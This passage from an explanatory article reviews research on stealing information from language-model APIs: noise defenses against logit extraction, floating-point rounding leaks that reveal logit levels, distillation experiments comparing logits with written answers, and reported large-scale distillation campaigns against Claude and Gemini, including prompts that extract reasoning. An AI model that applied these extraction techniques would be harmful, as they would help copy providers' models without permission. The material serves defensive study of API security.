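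Their best scheme first applies the softplus function, log(1 + exp(x)), which leaves large positive logits almost unchanged and squeezes negative ones toward zero. The scheme then adds normally distributed noise to a quarter of the logits. The table compares this scheme with the same noise alone. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities are from the originals, with 0 meaning no change.

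| Defense | MMLU score | KL divergence | Overlap in the 50 likeliest tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.78% | 0 | 100% |
| Noise alone | 55.28% | 0.12 | 85% |
| Softplus, then noise | 56.55% | 3.27 | 94% |

Boyle and colleagues prefer the softplus version because the model keeps most of its exam score. It is a bad choice for developers who use logprobs as confidence scores, since a KL divergence of 3.27 means the reported probabilities are far from the originals. Softplus causes nearly all of this distortion, with a divergence of 3.22 before any noise is added, and it gives no protection by itself because an attacker can reverse it. Noise alone keeps the probabilities much closer to the originals, lowers the exam score by 2.5 points, and withstood the attacks in the tests. The group suspects that more sophisticated averaging could defeat it.

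The experiments covered only the width, so they don't show how well noise protects the rest of the layer. The details of the noise also matter. When the group applied softplus and then a constant shift of 1 instead of normally distributed noise, an attack estimated the width at about 3,600, close to the true 4,096.

The bias-only attack would still work if a provider added noise only to the logprobs it reports and kept choosing tokens from the true logits to preserve text quality. The attack uses only the chosen tokens, so noise in the logprobs would not affect it.

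No provider is known to add noise on purpose. Logprobs vary slightly between identical requests, but Chauvin and colleagues describe this as a normal feature of running language models. A study of how models round their logits also found evidence that OpenAI added no noise to GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.

### Leaks through rounding

Computers store each logit in a format with a limited set of possible values. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (ICLR 2026), Zhang, Rando and colleagues used a single reply to identify the format a model uses. Each of the 20 logprobs equals a logit minus the same constant. The method searches for a constant that can be added to every logprob to give a value the format allows. BF16, a common 16-bit format, has only 65,536 values, so the first logprob leaves at most 65,536 candidates for the constant. The other 19 logprobs eliminate nearly all the wrong candidates,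 and the search takes milliseconds.

According to the group's web post, *precision extraction*, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 use BF16 logits. Random noise would have destroyed the rounding pattern, so these models' logprobs probably had none. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 appeared to use a 32-bit format, but the method also gives that result when no coarser format fits, so their logprobs could still contain noise. The group thought an attacker would gain little from knowing the format. But finding the correct constant to add to the logprobs also reveals the absolute level of the logits, which couldn't be recovered from probabilities if computers didn't round.

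*Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, October 2026) showed that an attacker can find this level without any logprobs. The method relies on computers rounding large numbers more coarsely than small ones. In the 32-bit format, for example, the gap between neighboring values is twice as large just above 32 as just below it.

Suppose two tokens have logits of 30 and 28 in one model, and 29.875 and 27.875 in another. The gap is 2 in both, so the probabilities are identical. The attacker adds 2 to the first token's logit and slightly more than 4 to the second's. In exact arithmetic, the second token would win in both models. In the first model, however, both sums reach 32, where floating-point numbers are too far apart to record the slight extra, so the tokens tie and the first wins if the software breaks ties in its favor. In the second model, the sums stay below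 32, the extra is recorded, and the second token wins. The attacker can therefore tell from the chosen token which model has the higher logits. If the attacker knows the logits' approximate range, at most 52 such queries give both logits exactly.

Chen and Gong tested the method on 11 open models with up to 4 billion parameters. They also ran it through vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, three programs for serving open models. On the small model Qwen3-0.6B, it succeeded for all 128 prompts in each program, using about 119 calls per prompt on average. They also extracted the whole last layer of a tiny model with 512 tokens and h = 64 from chosen tokens alone, which took about 1.4 million token choices. The new leak accounted for only about 1.8% of these choices, and ordinary binary search used the rest. The leak supplied one component of the layer that the gaps between logits leave out, but the matrix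 G is still unknown.

Chen and Gong did not test a commercial API, where the method might be harder to use because it requires the logits to stay exactly the same from one query to the next. When they changed how many requests the computer processed together, the logits shifted slightly, and 15 of 16 recovered pairs came out different. Occasional wrong replies are less of a problem. In a simulation where 10% of replies were wrong, repeating queries until the answer was clear gave the right result in 2,502 of 2,520 attempts, but used about five times as many queries.

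The proposed fix subtracts the largest logit from every logit before adding the bias. The logits in both example models then become 0 and −2, so no bias can distinguish the two models. Much existing software already does this subtraction to avoid overflow, but the fix works only if the subtraction comes before the bias. In the tests, the fix removed all 2,578 differences that the attack had exploited, and it didn't change the chosen token for any of 9,216 random sets of biases. It doesn't change the gaps between logits, so the ordinary bias-only attack works as well as before.

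## Do the restrictions stop someone copying what the model can do?

Restricting logprobs and logit bias doesn't stop someone from copying a model's abilities, because customers can still train an imitation on the model's text alone. This is called distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's outputs. The student may have a different size and design, and its weights needn't resemble the teacher's. A stolen last layer, by contrast, is an exact piece of the original model but can't do anything by itself.

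The restrictions do remove the more informative kind of output. In the earlier example, a model gave three tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If a student model is trained on those probabilities, one query shows that the second token was a reasonable choice and the third a poor one. If it is trained only on text, one query provides a single token, usually the first. That token carries about 1.3 bits of information on average. A full set of logits from a model with a hidden dimension of 1,024 depends on 1,024 numbers, which could carry about 16,000 bits at 16 bits each.

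But training a student model doesn't require most of those bits, since many of them describe tokens that the teacher would almost never generate. A written answer also contains the steps from the question to the solution, which the scores for a single position don't include.

### An experiment with a small model

In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of output directly. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems. This raised its score from 4.0% to 44.6%, and they used the fine-tuned model as the teacher. They then trained students, starting from the original Qwen3-0.6B, and measured how much of the 40.6-point gain each one recovered. A student that scored 26.9%, for example, had recovered (26.9 − 4.0) / 40.6, or 56%.

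| What the student learned from | Training material | Math score | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | Wikipedia text | 7.4% | 8% |
| Top-k scores, simplest method | Wikipedia text | 15.3% | 28% |
| Full logits | Wikipedia text | 10.2% | 15% |
| Top-k scores | Math problems | 8.8% | 12% |
| Full logits | Math problems | 26.9% | 56% |
| 2,000 written answers | Math problems | 43.0% | 96% |
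| Written answers and logits | Both | 45.7% | 103% |

Each figure is an average of three training runs. The test had 500 problems, so the student that learned from written answers got only about eight fewer right than the teacher, and it needed 2,000 answers to get there. At the original attack's rate of 0.25 queries per logit, just measuring the width of this model would take about 260,000 queries.

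The student learned very little from top-k scores on math problems. It recovered 12%, close to the 8% that a student recovered with no teacher, and the three runs ranged from 8% to 14%.

Text did better than full logits, even though logits contain more information, probably because the logit students saw the teacher's scores only at positions in the prompts they were given, and never along a solution that the teacher was writing. A customer who asks a real API for logprobs gets them for every token the model writes, together with the text. Nie and colleagues accept that collecting scores step by step along an answer is equivalent to having the answer, so the 12% applies only to a thief who ignores the text.

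The results on Wikipedia text also suggest that how well a student matches the teacher's probabilities can be a misleading measure of protection. Full logits removed 97% of the KL divergence that remained without a teacher, but recovered only 15% of the math gain. The simplest top-k method increased the divergence but recovered 28% of the gain. Nie and colleagues found that this method copied the teacher's first choice of token better than a more elaborate one did (81% agreement against 76%), though it distorted the probabilities of unlikely tokens. Getting the first choice right apparently helped more with math.

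They repeated the experiment with short programming problems, on which fine-tuning had raised the teacher's score from 2.0% to 29.0%. Students trained on top-k scores recovered 46% of the gain, compared with 44% for full logits and 100% for written answers. The difference between 46% and 44% is well within the variation between runs, so hiding most of the logits gave no measurable protection here. Their explanation is that a student has to see worked solutions to learn math, but can learn more of the programming skill from the scores for the prompt.

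These figures come from tests where copying was easy. The teacher and students had the same design and the same starting weights, so the students had to learn only what fine-tuning had added. Someone copying a commercial model usually has neither advantage. When the teacher had 1.7 billion parameters and the student had 0.6 billion, top-k scores no longer helped the student match the teacher's probabilities, and full logits helped only a little. The group didn't measure how much ability carried over between models of different sizes or families. The 96% is therefore best read as how much of one narrow skill a student can learn from text under good conditions.

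### How much a top-k reply hides

Nie and colleagues also worked out how much a top-k reply leaves unknown about the teacher's probabilities at one position. They measure this with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they have no tokens in common.

Suppose a model has ten tokens and the API returns the top two. If it returns normalized logprobs, meaning logprobs calculated over the whole vocabulary, the customer sees 60% and 30%, and knows that the other eight tokens share the remaining 10%, but not how they share it. In the two most different cases, that 10% goes to entirely different tokens, so the ambiguity is 0.1.

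If the API returns only relative scores, the customer learns that the first token is twice as likely as the second, but not how likely the two are together. Count the first token as 6 units and the second as 3. Each of the eight hidden tokens could have anything from 0 to 3 units, because none can be likelier than the second. Together they could have up to 24 units out of 33, so the hidden probability could be anywhere from 0 to 73%. The general formula for this worst case is

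U_k = (l − k) × exp(τ) / (Z + (l − k) × exp(τ)),

where l is the size of the vocabulary, τ is the lowest logit the API returned, and Z is the sum of the exponentials of the returned logits. In the example, l − k is 8, exp(τ) is 3 and Z is 9.

The group calculated both measures at 3,200 positions for the math teacher. With k = 20, the hidden probability averaged 17.6%, but the worst-case ambiguity from relative scores averaged 0.908. The ambiguity is so high because the formula allows each of the 151,916 hidden tokens to be as likely as the 20th. With k = 100, the ambiguity was still 0.809. OpenAI's API returns normalized logprobs, so the 17.6% better indicates what its top-20 limit would hide.

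A thief who knows the teacher's base model can narrow the possibilities. The worst case would fall from 0.908 to 0.492 if fine-tuning had raised no hidden token's logit by more than 1, but that was false for this teacher, and even a limit of 5 failed at 21% of positions. The formula also treats every position separately, so a thief might do better by using patterns across replies to different prompts.

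### What full logprobs would allow

One such pattern is the low rank of the logits across many prompts and continuations. In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) extended their earlier proof to models that, like real ones, have this pattern only approximately. A model with an exact logit rank of d is equivalent to a simple machine that stores d numbers. Each new token multiplies those numbers by a matrix, and another matrix turns them into logits. The learner sends texts of its choice and gets back the logprob of every possible next token. The time and number of queries needed to build an imitation grow only polynomially with the rank, vocabulary size and text length.

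Learning from samples of the model's text alone can be much harder. Even a model with a logit rank of 2 can encode a problem called noisy parity. The model generates a string of random bits, then a final bit that shows whether a secret subset of them contains an odd number of ones, though this bit is sometimes wrong. Researchers widely believe that no efficient method can find the subset from such samples. But this applies only to a learner who can't choose the prompts. An API customer could find the subset by changing one bit at a time and repeating each prompt until the errors averaged out, so the result doesn't show that an API limited to text is safe from distillation.

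The theorem also does not yet give a practical attack. It requires the error of a low-rank approximation to shrink quickly as its rank d grows, in proportion to a large power of 1/d. In OLMo 2 1B, an open model, the error shrank only as about 1/d^0.1, so halving it would take a rank about 1,000 times higher. Golowich and colleagues ran a simplified version of their algorithm on an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The copy wrote readable but odd sentences, including one about a baby bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper".

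Most APIs don't return the full logprobs that the method needs. Where an API still accepts logit bias, an attacker could use it to rebuild them, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the best attack that uses only logit bias would need about 370,000 queries per prompt. That would fall to about 15,000 if the attacker had already mapped the last layer of a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096. Limits on logprobs therefore obstruct this method, which is backed by a proof. They don't prevent distillation from text, which works even though it lacks such a proof.

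### Distillation of commercial models

The large campaigns that AI companies reported in 2026 collected text. In February, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had gathered over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. According to the report, Alibaba added a fixed prompt to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, then used the transcripts to fine-tune its Qwen models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign that used over 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. Neither company mentions logprobs in describing these campaigns. The campaigns were far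 larger than the Qwen experiment, which used 2,000 answers, presumably because the copiers wanted a wide range of abilities rather than one narrow skill.

The defenses therefore deal with accounts and reasoning text. Anthropic looks for networks of fake accounts, requires some suspicious customers to verify their identity, and blocks requests that its classifiers identify as extraction attempts. It also gives customers a summary of Claude's reasoning and encrypts the original. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that customers could get Claude to print the encrypted reasoning by editing earlier parts of a conversation, so the API now rejects such edits on Anthropic's newest models. The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend subtly altering replies to suspected distillers, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*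 (2026). Anthropic estimates in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that its new methods have cut the data taken by about 90 to 99%. OpenAI reported that attempts to extract earlier reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026). But summaries are still useful to a copier. In an Anthropic test described in 许's Chinese news article *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a student model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a programming benchmark, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%.
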